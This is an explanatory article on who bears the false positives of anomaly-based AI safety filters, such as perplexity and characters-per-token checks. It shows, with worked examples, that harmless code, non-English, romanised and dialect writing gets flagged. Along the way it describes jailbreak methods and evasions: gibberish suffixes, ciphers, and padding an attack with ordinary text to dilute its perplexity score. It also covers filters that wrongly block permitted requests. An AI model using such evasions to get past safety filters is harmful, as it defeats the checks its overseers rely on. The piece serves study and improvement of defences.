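# Who bears the false positives of anomaly-based AI safety filters

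## What is an anomaly-based safety filter, and what counts as a false positive?

Companies that offer AI assistants usually add software that looks for misuse. Much of this software judges subject matter, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a weapon. An anomaly-based filter instead flags an input because it is statistically unusual, without judging whether the content is harmful. The idea predates AI assistants. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) described anomaly detection on computer networks as treating whatever is unusual for a given user or machine as suspect, and contrasted it with deciding in advance which behaviour is undesirable and looking for that.

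Developers began using anomaly-based filters on language models because of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. By 2023, attackers could produce jailbreaks automatically, using a program that searches for a string of characters that stops the model from refusing when added to a harmful request. These strings usually read as nonsense. A jailbreak that contains such a string is a gibberish attack, while one in readable language is a fluent attack.

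In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tried to detect gibberish attacks by their perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. A model reads text as tokens, which range from a whole word to part of a character, and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity is high when the model gave most of the actual tokens a low probability.

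A lot of harmless text is also improbable. Depending on its training data, a model may assign low probability to a line of code, a medical abbreviation, or a sentence that starts in Spanish and ends in English. A filter that treats low probability as a warning sign could therefore wrongly flag some people's text far more often than others'.

### Where a filter sits and what follows a flag

NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, a documentation page for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, describes perplexity checks that run on a prompt before the model receives it. Assistants also open emails and web pages for their users, and an attacker can hide instructions there. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity threshold on this retrieved text. When the text is an email, the filter scores the sender's writing, and the sender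 may never have used the assistant.

Other filters read a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a prompt. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) presents a detector that compares a prompt's activations with a reference space its designers built from harmless prompts. This detector is anomaly-based, although it examines the model's internal representation of how a request is framed and never scores the wording directly. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, instead trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognise harmful requests from the activations of Google's Gemini models. Google now runs such probes on versions of Gemini that the public uses.

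A filter can also check what the model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that checks an answer together with the prompt while the model is still producing the answer.

The consequences of a flag range from nothing the user would notice to the loss of an account. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its own apps sent requests that its classifiers flagged as touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. The company said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that some of the requests were harmless. Developers who reached the model through its programming interface got an outright refusal instead, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology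 safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives. The current model still has safeguards in cybersecurity and biomedicine, and organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for a version meant for them, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI holds some requests back for an additional automated check, which delays the answer. For its GPT-5.6 models, a series of recent requests that look risky can lead OpenAI to check everything an account sends, whatever the subject. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers, OpenAI can also temporarily suspend a customer's access to a model after enough suspicious traffic. If the customer has given each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off a single user, after human review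 and warnings. Without these identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access, including people whose requests were never flagged.

Milder designs send flagged traffic to further checks instead of blocking it immediately. In the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first classifier passed roughly 10% of traffic to a slower and more accurate one, and only the second could block an answer. Jain and colleagues judged their perplexity filter too heavy-handed to use alone and suggested sending high-perplexity prompts to other defences.

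Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies concern systems that look for dangerous subject matter, so they don't show how anyone handles flags from an anomaly-based filter. But an operator could respond in any of the same ways to a flag based on a perplexity score, and how much a false positive harms the user depends heavily on which response the operator chooses.

### Unusual form and harmful content

A system that looks for dangerous subject matter is normally a harm classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to judge whether text is harmful or abusive. A guard model is a harm classifier, usually a language model itself, that screens the prompts sent to another language model or the answers it gives.

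Jain and colleagues set their filter's cut-off at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of bluntly worded harmful requests, so every request in the collection passes. The filter lets through a correctly spelled request for bomb-making instructions because its wording is ordinary. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) documents the same gap in a commercial setting. The security company Sangfor found that its guardrail had let through requests for help with gambling operations. According to the paper, detectors of surface anomalies also miss requests like these because their phrasing is not unusual.

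Harm classifiers and anomaly-based filters look for different things, so they make mistakes for different reasons. A harm classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and if those people marked harmless dialect as rude, the classifier will tend to repeat the mistake. A perplexity filter doesn't use such labels. Its errors come from the text its scoring model learned from and from where the cut-off is set. A toxicity classifier's error rates across groups are therefore only indirect evidence about a perplexity filter's. This matters in practice because researchers have tested harm classifiers group by group much more often than they have tested anomaly-based filters that way.

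Still, the separation is less clean than the definitions suggest, because a trained classifier can learn unusual form as a shortcut to its label. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to tell attacks from harmless prompts, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples. The usual test used new examples from datasets the classifier had trained on, while a stricter test used a dataset held out of training entirely. One model's score fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in the stricter one, on a scale where 1 means the classifier always ranks an attack above a harmless prompt and 0.5 means guessing.

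This is partly because the classifiers had learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. They could identify one harmless dataset by its email formatting and particular attack datasets by certain patterns of code. Across the models, 28% to 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts that depended on which datasets were in the training mix. A harm classifier that relies on such shortcuts might well flag a programmer's harmless prompt because of how it looks. This is an inference, since Fomin measured shortcuts to datasets and did not test groups of users.

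### Thresholds and error rates

Most of these filters reduce an input to a score and flag it if the score is above (or below) a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, and one way is calibration, which means setting it so that the filter flags a chosen share of a sample of harmless inputs. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their harm classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. When they ran their final system on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05%.

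Thresholds for anomaly-based filters have not always been set this way. Jain and colleagues based theirs on harmful requests. NVIDIA based the default for one of its checks on the second-lowest perplexity among 50 gibberish attacks.

At a given threshold, a filter's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. If an operator lowers a perplexity threshold to catch more attacks, the false positive rate rises or at best stays the same. To handle this trade-off for their probes, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of errors. They put the most weight on false alarms about prompts unrelated to cyberattacks, though another team could defend different weights.

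Published rates for perplexity filters vary widely. NVIDIA reports that the check just mentioned caught 49 of 50 gibberish attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.04%. The first figure follows from the choice of threshold, so it is hardly a test. A second NVIDIA check, which divides a prompt's length by its perplexity, caught 31% of a broader set of jailbreaks and flagged 7.4% of harmless prompts. Jain and colleagues caught practically every gibberish attack, but they also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions when they scored each prompt as a whole and about 9% when they scored it in ten-token windows. The false positive rate of perplexity filtering therefore depends on the threshold, the model that does the scoring and the harmless text used for testing.

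A flag is a false positive if the input was harmless, even if it was also unusual. For example, a filter with an English-language scoring model might flag a page of harmless Welsh poetry. The flag is a false positive even if the filter correctly measured the page as improbable under that model. Deciding which inputs are harmless can also be difficult. When NVIDIA's staff manually reviewed the false positives of the length-based check, they found that some examples in the dataset had the wrong label.

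False positive rates also depend on the unit being counted. Anthropic's figure of under 5% for Fable 5 refers to sessions, which may contain many prompts, so it isn't comparable to a rate per prompt. At a rate of 1% per prompt, a person who sends 100 harmless prompts a day would get at least one flag on about 63% of days if flags were random. But when a person's way of writing causes the flags, the same people get flagged repeatedly, which is particularly bad for them if the operator counts flags per account.

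A filter's false positive rate for a group of users is the share of that group's harmless inputs that it flags. To measure this rate for speakers of African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, a researcher would run the filter on harmless prompts written by these speakers and count how many it flags. This requires knowing who wrote each prompt, which common test sets do not record. For instance, *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) measures false positives on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, and QNLI, a set of questions paired with sentences from Wikipedia. A researcher can use these sets to calculate an average false positive rate, but cannot break it down by author.

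### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate filter can be wrong most of the times it flags a prompt, because attacks are rare. If 1 in 1,000 prompts is an attack, a filter with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 900 attacks and 9,990 harmless prompts out of 1,000,000.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
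| Harmless prompts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All prompts | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 flagged prompts, 900, or about 8%, are actual attacks. The filter therefore flags about eleven harmless prompts for each attack it stops. Catching every attack would raise the share of correct flags only to 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. The share of prompts that are attacks is assumed, and all of these figures would be worse if attacks were rarer.

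Axelsson gave the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for an illness that 1 person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. In Axelsson's network example, 20 of 1,000,000 daily records belonged to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Axelsson expected that a security officer who faced mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all. When a filter refuses a request automatically, no officer reviews the alarm, and the user bears the error directly.

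### Why designers found unusualness attractive

A perplexity filter needs no list of known attacks. A new gibberish string is about as improbable as the previous one, so the filter can catch it the first time it appears. By contrast, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a system that can learn from a new jailbreak technique only after Sangfor's team writes it up with at least 30 examples.

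Anomaly-based filters were also attractive because they were cheap to run. NVIDIA computes perplexity with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, and reports an average of 115 milliseconds per check on a graphics processor. By comparison, an earlier generation of Anthropic's harm classifiers added 23% to computing costs, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and Kramár and colleagues warn that screening everything with a second model of similar ability could double them. This advantage has shrunk because probes reuse activations the model already computes. The best probes in the Gemini work performed about as well as a full language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

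NVIDIA warns that both of its checks are meant for English and will produce "significantly more false positives" on other text, including code. It doesn't give a rate for such text, and one can't be inferred from the headline rate of 0.04%. In the worked example, suppose that 20,000 of the 999,000 harmless prompts come from people whose writing the scoring model predicts badly, and that the filter flags a quarter of those prompts. That group receives 5,000 flags, and everyone else receives the remaining 4,990, a rate of about 0.5%. The average is still 1%, the same as if the flags fell evenly on everyone, so an operator can't tell from a low average whose prompts are being flagged.

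## How do these filters score text, and which ordinary text scores as unusual?

Whose harmless prompts a perplexity filter flags depends on how the filter turns text into a number. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, use the standard formula. For a text made of the tokens x₁ to xₜ,

perplexity = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

The term p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the scoring model assigned to token i based on the tokens before it. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities, flips the sign and exponentiates the result. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20.

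Many of these filters use the model GPT-2 to score text. Software for GPT-2 usually skips the first word of a message because nothing comes before it. In the message "Can you fix my bike tomorrow", that leaves five words to score. Suppose GPT-2 gives them the following (invented) probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Minus the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| you | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| fix | 0.02 | 3.91 |
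| my | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| bike | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| tomorrow | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The last column adds up to 12.43, or 2.49 per token, so the perplexity is about 12. Now suppose the writer types "tmrw" instead. The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, may have no single token for this spelling. If it produces "t", "mr" and "w", and these have probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.05, the total rises to 24.64 over seven tokens, or 3.52 per token, and the perplexity rises to about 34. One respelled word nearly triples the message's score, even though any friend of the writer would understand the message. In the middle of a sentence, the respelling could also make the next few words harder for the model to predict.

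### Whole prompts and windows

A single "tmrw" would hardly change the score of a long message, because the formula averages over all the tokens. An attacker can exploit this by surrounding a gibberish string with a lot of ordinary text. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a second version of their filter, which splits the prompt into consecutive windows of ten tokens, scores each one, and flags the prompt if any window exceeds the threshold.

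Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens. Ninety are ordinary, with an average of 2.5 in the table's last column, and ten in a row are odd, with an average of 7. The perplexity of the whole prompt is about 19, compared with 12 if every token were ordinary. But a window containing only the odd tokens has a perplexity of about 1,100. When Jain and colleagues changed the attack program to also search for low-perplexity strings, its attacks almost always got past the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% got past the windowed one.

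Harmless prompts can also contain unusual stretches. Someone might write in plain English and then paste an error message, list five medicines or quote their grandmother in Tagalog. The rest of the prompt can't offset that stretch's score, and a longer prompt has more windows in which such a stretch could occur. Windowing doesn't always produce more false positives, however, because the threshold also changes. Jain and colleagues set it at the highest perplexity of any window in AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests they also used to set their whole-prompt threshold.

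They tested both versions on AlpacaEval's everyday instructions with five chat models, each of which did its own scoring. The average false positive rates of about 6% and 9% conceal large differences between the models:

| Scoring model | Flagged, whole prompt | Flagged, ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
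| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |

Every row used the same instructions and rule for setting the threshold, and only the scoring model differed. The rule probably adds to the spread because the threshold is a maximum. The AdvBench request that a model predicts worst sets the limit for everyone, and that request may differ between models.

The rule also sets the threshold without reference to how harmless people write. AdvBench consists of short English requests in much the same blunt style, so its highest perplexity is roughly the upper limit for that style. A person who writes in another style can exceed the threshold with text that is ordinary for them. This is an inference from how the threshold was set, since Jain and colleagues did not sort the flagged instructions by style or author.

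They called dropping one in ten harmless queries "untenable". They suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences and using the flags in a wider effort to identify malicious users. The second use could be hard on anyone whose normal writing scores high.

Later tests mostly found false positive rates at least as high. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM Research rebuilt the whole-prompt filter for *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), using GPT-2 as the scorer and the same AdvBench rule. Their published accuracy, precision and recall imply that the filter flagged about 10% of 9,543 harmless prompts in one test set and about 15% of 10,327 in another. It caught only 9% of the attacks in the first set and 0.3% in the second, where most attacks were written in readable language. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) reports results for a perplexity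 filter that amount to flagging 12% of harmless prompts.

*SelfGrader* (2026), by contrast, reports notably high false positive rates on everyday instructions, maths problems and coding tasks for three other defences, but not for the perplexity filter it tested. But that filter missed 62% of gibberish attacks, so its threshold was presumably much looser than the one Jain and colleagues used. An operator can probably set a perplexity filter to avoid flagging most people, but it may then miss many of the attacks it was designed to catch.

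### The harmless prompts that scored highest

Alon and Kamfonas looked at what the high-scoring harmless prompts contained. They used GPT-2 to score about 175,000 prompts from seven collections:

- 116,862 general instructions
- 24,926 science and reasoning problems
- 11,873 questions about a passage of text
- 10,000 instructions about Python code
- 6,994 messages that people had sent to GPT-4
- 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage
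- 998 passages from a dataset for extracting facts from documents

The study compared harmless prompts with 1,407 prompts from the program that generates gibberish attacks. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Most harmless prompts in proper English scored far lower, but some scored ten times as high as the attacks.

The high scores tended to come from single words and short phrases in the middle of a conversation, especially when the text contained non-English tokens, mathematical expressions, programming code, misspelled English or irregular symbols. Alon and Kamfonas identified these kinds of text by inspecting each collection. They showed that ordinary text of these kinds can score as high as an attack, but did not publish a false positive rate for any of them.

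Short messages are more likely to score high because they have few other tokens to offset an unusual one. The message "bike tmrw?" would score even higher than the earlier example, "Can you fix my bike tmrw". Some messages, including "yes", "thanks", "ok" and "continue", had no perplexity score, probably because GPT-2 needs at least one earlier token to predict from. These are among the most common messages people send a chatbot, so whoever builds a filter has to decide how to handle them. One option is to score each message together with the conversation before it, since these replies make sense only in that context.

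Alon and Kamfonas instead added the prompt's length as a second input. Gibberish attacks are normally long, because the attacker attaches a long string to a complete request, while many of the harmless prompts with huge perplexities were very short. They trained a small classifier on perplexity and length and graded it by its F2 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, giving the detection rate more weight. The classifier scored 94.2% on the test data, compared with 87.2% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000 alone. It caught 355 of 359 gibberish attacks but none of the 23 jailbreaks that people had written by hand.

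Alon and Kamfonas say that the added length "resolved the false positives", which seems right for the prompts they had. The people it helps are those who send short messages. Someone who sends a long message full of misspellings, or several paragraphs in a language that GPT-2 predicts badly, produces text that is both long and high in perplexity. That is the combination the classifier learned to treat as an attack. None of the seven collections was put together to represent such writers, so the test says little about how they would fare. (Alon and Kamfonas themselves say that data closer to real conversations would have been better.)

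### Two rules that pull in opposite directions

Developers can switch on two perplexity checks in the NeMo Guardrails toolkit by adding a few lines to a settings file. Both use GPT-2 Large. The first scores the beginning and end of a prompt separately, because attackers attach gibberish there, and flags the prompt if either score exceeds 1,845.65. That threshold is nearly twice the 1,000 that Alon and Kamfonas tried, which may help explain why NVIDIA measured a false positive rate of only 0.04%.

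The second check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is above 89.79, so low perplexity makes a flag more likely. If the software counts length in characters, a 2,000-character prompt is flagged when its perplexity is below about 22. NVIDIA doesn't explain the reasoning, but the check may be meant to catch handwritten jailbreaks, which are often long and fluent. Alon and Kamfonas found that these jailbreaks have perplexity similar to that of ordinary text, so a rule against high perplexity misses them.

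Ordinary text can also be long and fluent. NVIDIA set the threshold at the average score of the jailbreaks in its dataset. The harmless prompts had a much lower average, 27.11, but one of them had the highest score in the dataset, 3,418.62. NVIDIA's staff found that many of the false positives resembled system prompts, the detailed instructions that developers write to set up a chatbot. NVIDIA says the check should be safe for simple question answering. A person who writes long, orderly instructions seems more likely to be wrongly flagged than someone who asks a quick question.

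When both checks are on, a long prompt passes only if it is neither too hard nor too easy to predict. Text in another script can fail either way, though it is less obvious that it can be too easy to predict.

Computers store text as bytes. In the usual encoding, a basic Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter takes two, and a Chinese character or a letter of Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, takes three. GPT-2's tokenizer starts from bytes and joins the sequences that were common in its mostly English training text. Common English words become single tokens, but a letter from a script that was rare in that text can remain split across more than one token.

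Suppose the tokenizer splits each Hindi letter into two tokens. The first is the same for most letters of the script, and the second determines which letter it is. After a few words of Hindi, the model can easily predict that another Hindi letter is coming, so it might give the first token a probability of 0.8. It might give the second only 0.05, because it is poor at Hindi. The two tokens together have a probability of 0.04. If the letter were a single token, its perplexity would be 1 divided by 0.04, or 25. With two tokens, the perplexity is the square root of that, or 5. It is lower because half of the predictions are now easy, even though the model is no better at Hindi.

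At a perplexity of 5, the second check would flag any text longer than about 450 characters, or one paragraph. The probabilities are again invented. NVIDIA doesn't explain its warning about non-English text, so the role of bytes is an inference. If GPT-2 predicts a script badly even when it is split into pieces, the perplexity could instead rise towards the first check's threshold.

Tokenizers can split some languages into far more tokens than English. According to *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025), Burmese needs about 3.51 times as many bytes as English for the same content, a ratio called the "byte premium", and Shan, another language of Myanmar, needs about 3.94 times as many. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that GPT-2's tokenizer needs 19 times as many tokens for Shan as for English. At that rate, a ten-token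 window of Shan covers about as much content as half an English token.

The first check only examines text with more than 20 "words", which NVIDIA defines as strings separated by spaces. Chinese, Japanese and Thai mostly don't use spaces between words, so the check could count a whole paragraph as a few words and skip it. Hindi, Arabic and Russian do use spaces, so their text doesn't get this exemption.

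In the example in NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, the toolkit blocks a flagged prompt before it reaches the language model and replies, "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." Because the reply gives no reason, a person whose Hindi paragraph triggered the length rule couldn't tell that a shorter message might have gone through. NVIDIA also offers a trained jailbreak detector that isn't a perplexity filter, but it validated that detector on English prompts too and warns that it may perform differently on other inputs.

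### Counting characters per token

A filter can also look for signs of an attack in how a tokenizer splits the text. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposed a filter that needs only a tokenizer, not a scoring model. It targets harmful requests written in a cipher, such as one that shifts every letter three places down the alphabet. A capable language model may be able to decode such a request even when the guard model in front of it can't.

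A tokenizer gives a string its own token only if the string was common enough in the training text. Ordinary English words usually get their own tokens, but the tokenizer splits their ciphered versions into short fragments. In one example from the paper, GPT-4o's tokenizer turns 613 characters of English into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a letter-shift cipher is applied, the same text takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter divides the number of characters by the number of tokens and flags the text if the result is below a threshold.

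Zychlinski and Kainan took about 20,000 English prompts and encoded each one in five ways, including writing it backwards and replacing letters with similar-looking digits. They found the best threshold for each of four tokenizers, ranging from 2.69 for Qwen 3 to 2.92 for GPT-4o. On these prompts, the filter's overall accuracy was at least 99.7%. The results for individual encodings imply that it flagged under 1% of the ordinary English prompts with GPT-4o's tokenizer. It worked on texts as short as about three tokens. In the same tests, perplexity alone did not clearly separate encoded prompts from ordinary ones.

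The filter got much worse at telling encoded text from ordinary text when Zychlinski and Kainan added Chinese and Arabic. For Chinese, this is partly because the measure doesn't suit the language. Many Chinese words are one or two characters long, so even a tokenizer that gave every word its own token would often average fewer than 2.69 characters per token.

Their repair uses GPT-2's tokenizer as a second test, because it handles non-Latin scripts so badly. In their example, it splits a three-character Chinese greeting into six tokens. Each token becomes at least one character when converted back into text separately, so the six pieces total at least six characters. Dividing this by the original three gives 2 or more. For English, the pieces add up to exactly the original length, so the result is 1. A result above 1 therefore indicates a non-Latin script, and the filter can avoid mistaking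 the text for a cipher. However, this means it can't catch a cipher written in Chinese or Arabic characters. Zychlinski and Kainan left such attacks aside because they found no concrete evidence on how often the attacks succeed.

### Latin letters without English words

Zychlinski and Kainan tested ordinary text only in English, Chinese and Arabic. They did not test romanised text (such as Hindi or Arabic written in Latin letters) or any Latin-script language other than English. The repair's effect on people who write in these ways must be inferred from how it works and from measurements of tokenizers.

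The repair probably does nothing for romanised text. GPT-2's tokenizer can handle every basic Latin letter, so the second test gives exactly 1, as it does for English, and the text still has to pass the original threshold. A person could therefore be exempt when typing Hindi in Devanagari but not when typing the same sentence in Latin letters.

Romanised text would fall below the threshold if the tokenizer split it finely enough. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, measured tokens per word on real social media posts, using GPT-4o's tokenizer and others. Their figures can be used to calculate the average word length, including the space after each word, that a text would need to reach 2.92 characters per token.

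| Text | Tokens per word (GPT-4o) | Characters per word needed |
|---|---|---|
| English translations of Hindi-English posts | 1.36 | 4.0 |
| Romanised Hindi posts | 1.45 | 4.2 |
| Posts mixing romanised Hindi and English | 1.61 | 4.7 |
| Romanised Marathi posts | 2.14 | 6.2 |

Romanised Hindi has many short words, such as "hai" and "kya", which take four characters each with the space. Posts in it may therefore be close to the threshold, and some may score as unusual. The risk looks higher for romanised Marathi, where the average word would need more than five letters plus the space to avoid scoring as unusual. Text can score this way without any cipher, because the tokenizer's training data contained fewer of these spellings than of English ones.

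Languages that have always used the Latin alphabet can have the same problem. Arimbur and colleagues report that GPT-4o's tokenizer needs 1.81 times as many tokens for sentences in Mizo, a language of north-eastern India, as for English sentences with the same meaning. If the Mizo and English sentences have about the same number of characters, and English averages 4.8 characters per token as in the example above, Mizo averages about 2.6, which is under the threshold. The filter could therefore flag much of what people write in Mizo.

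*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared tokens per word in African languages, most of which use the Latin alphabet. With the same tokenizer, the median language needed 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English. By the same arithmetic, its words would have to be about 15% longer than English words to stay above 2.92. Some African languages do have long words, so the median alone isn't enough to tell whether they stay above that threshold.

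Languages with a lot of text online fare better. *Inherited Weights* (2026) reports that Brazilian Portuguese needed only 1.15 to 1.22 times as many tokens as English in two translations of the same declaration. That would leave it at about 4 characters per token, well clear of the threshold, although the paper may have used a different tokenizer.

Accents make the repair harder to predict. GPT-2's tokenizer probably splits some of the dotted and tone-marked letters of Yoruba or Vietnamese into bytes, which would raise the second test's value slightly above 1. Depending on the operator's threshold, the filter might then exempt the text as if it were Chinese. A Yoruba speaker who leaves out the marks, as many people do when typing quickly, would lose any exemption.

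Some related evidence comes from AI-text detectors, which try to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) reports that in a test in 18 languages, competing detectors largely failed on non-Latin scripts and on Latin-script languages with many accented letters, such as Czech and Polish. The paper attributes this to finer splitting of text into tokens, which makes the probability estimates of two of the detectors less stable. These detectors rely on token probabilities, as perplexity filters do, but their error rates don't carry over to safety filters, which have a different job.

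Zychlinski and Kainan also describe a version of their filter for partly encoded prompts, which slides a window of five tokens along the text. Like windowed perplexity, it would react to a short unusual stretch, so it might flag a mostly English message that contains a Mizo place name or a line of romanised Marathi.

A newer tokenizer helps some of these writers much more than others. Arimbur and colleagues found that Hindi in its own script needed 4.78 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer, but only 1.57 times as many with GPT-4o's. For Mizo, the ratio fell only from 1.96 to 1.81.

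## Why does a threshold set on one group of users fail on another?

If a filter scores some people's harmless writing as more unusual than other people's, it will flag them more often. How much more depends on the threshold, which operators usually set by calibration. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, define a calibrated threshold as a quantile:

threshold = the (1 − α) quantile of { s(x) : x in C }

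C is a sample of harmless prompts, s(x) is the score of prompt x, and α is the false positive rate the operator will accept. If C contains 200 prompts and α is 5%, the operator places the threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest scores, so the filter flags ten of the 200.

The 5% figure describes the sample. It applies to new prompts only if they resemble the sample, which calibration does not check.

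### A worked example

Suppose that a filter gives higher scores to more unusual text, and that the scores of most users' harmless prompts follow a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of these prompts.

Now suppose a second group's scores follow the same curve, shifted up by half a standard deviation. A prompt from this group crosses the threshold if it scores more than 1.83 standard deviations above the group's own average, and 3.4% of its prompts do. If the shift is a full standard deviation, the filter flags 9.2%.

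| Majority's false positive rate | Group half a standard deviation higher | Group one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 26.0% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

Raising the threshold reduces false positives for everyone, but it widens the relative gap between the groups' rates. In the last column, the second group's rate is about five times the majority's in the first row and about 18 times in the third.

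A group can also have a high false positive rate without a higher average score, so comparing averages would not reveal the problem. If the group's scores have the same average as the majority's but are spread 1.5 times as widely, a threshold of 2.33 flags 6% of its prompts.

Suppose the group whose scores are one standard deviation higher sends 5% of the traffic. The overall false positive rate is then 1.4%, which an operator aiming for 1% might well accept. But the group receives about a third of all false positives.

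Recalibrating the threshold on everyone's prompts barely helps, because 95% of the new sample still comes from the majority. The threshold rises to about 2.47, which brings the overall false positive rate back to 1%. The majority's rate falls to 0.7% and the smaller group's to 7.1%, but the smaller group still receives slightly more than a third of the false positives. Giving each group its own threshold would equalise the rates, but that has its own problems.

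### Twenty prompts

Most people send more than one prompt. Over 20 harmless prompts, a member of the majority has about an 18% chance of being flagged at least once, compared with about 86% for a member of the group one standard deviation higher.

These figures assume that flags are independent, but a person's writing style carries over between prompts. If lasting differences between people account for half of the variation in scores within each group, the chances fall to about 10% and 49%.

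This may not be better for the second group, because its members still get an average of about 1.8 flags per 20 prompts, compared with 0.2 for the majority. The flags now fall on fewer people, so those who are flagged at all average nearly four each instead of about two. In the extreme case, where all of a person's prompts score alike, the filter would flag every prompt from 9.2% of the group and none from the rest.

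### Why a smaller group may score higher

The example assumes a shift in scores. Research on outlier detection, the task of finding unusual records in data, gives a reason to expect one. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) warns that what counts as mainstream behaviour may reflect the habits of majority groups, in which case a detector will flag minorities as outliers more often.

Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020), in *FairOD*, showed the effect with simulated data. They started with two groups of equal size, then made one smaller relative to the other. As the imbalance grew, the smaller group's outlier scores rose and the detector flagged its members more often relative to the larger group's.

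Shekhar and colleagues also tested an autoencoder, a program that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The outlier score is the error in the rebuilt record. Training minimises the total error over all records, which favours learning common patterns. They did not give this detector people's race, sex or age, but they point out that other information, such as a postcode, can stand in for these. Spelling and word choice could do the same in a prompt.

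The study's six datasets included one of 3,982 tweets grouped by racial dialect, with four times as many in the majority group as in the African American group. For each dataset, the researchers measured how equal the two groups' flag rates were, with 1 as the ideal. Their corrected detector averaged close to 1, about nine times the ordinary autoencoder's result.

None of these detectors was a safety filter for a language model. They learned what was normal from the same data they searched for outliers, whereas what counts as normal for a perplexity filter depends on the text its scoring model was trained on. The simulation therefore supports the mechanism but provides little evidence of how large the effect would be in a perplexity filter. That depends on how far real groups' scores are shifted.

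### What counts as normal inside a model

Detectors that read a model's activations might seem to avoid the problem, since they don't score the wording directly. But they too need examples of normal prompts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, describe one such detector, called MTK. It works in four steps:

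1. A language model processes text in a series of layers. MTK records the activations for the prompt's last token at each layer.
2. It compares these activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it ranks all 1,600 from nearest to farthest and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. If the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, the average is 5.5. If three harmful prompts are nearer than any harmless one, it is 8.5.
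3. The averages from all the layers form a sequence. MTK gives this to an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits data at random and treats a record as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. The forest learns only from the sequences of harmless prompts.
4. MTK flags the prompt if the forest's score exceeds a quantile of the scores of harmless prompts.

Harmful examples affect the ranks in MTK, so it is not a pure anomaly-based filter. But the forest is used to detect any departure from the usual sequence, even one that makes a prompt look less harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues found that, on three of four models, one family of attacks had fewer harmful prompts nearby than ordinary harmless prompts did.

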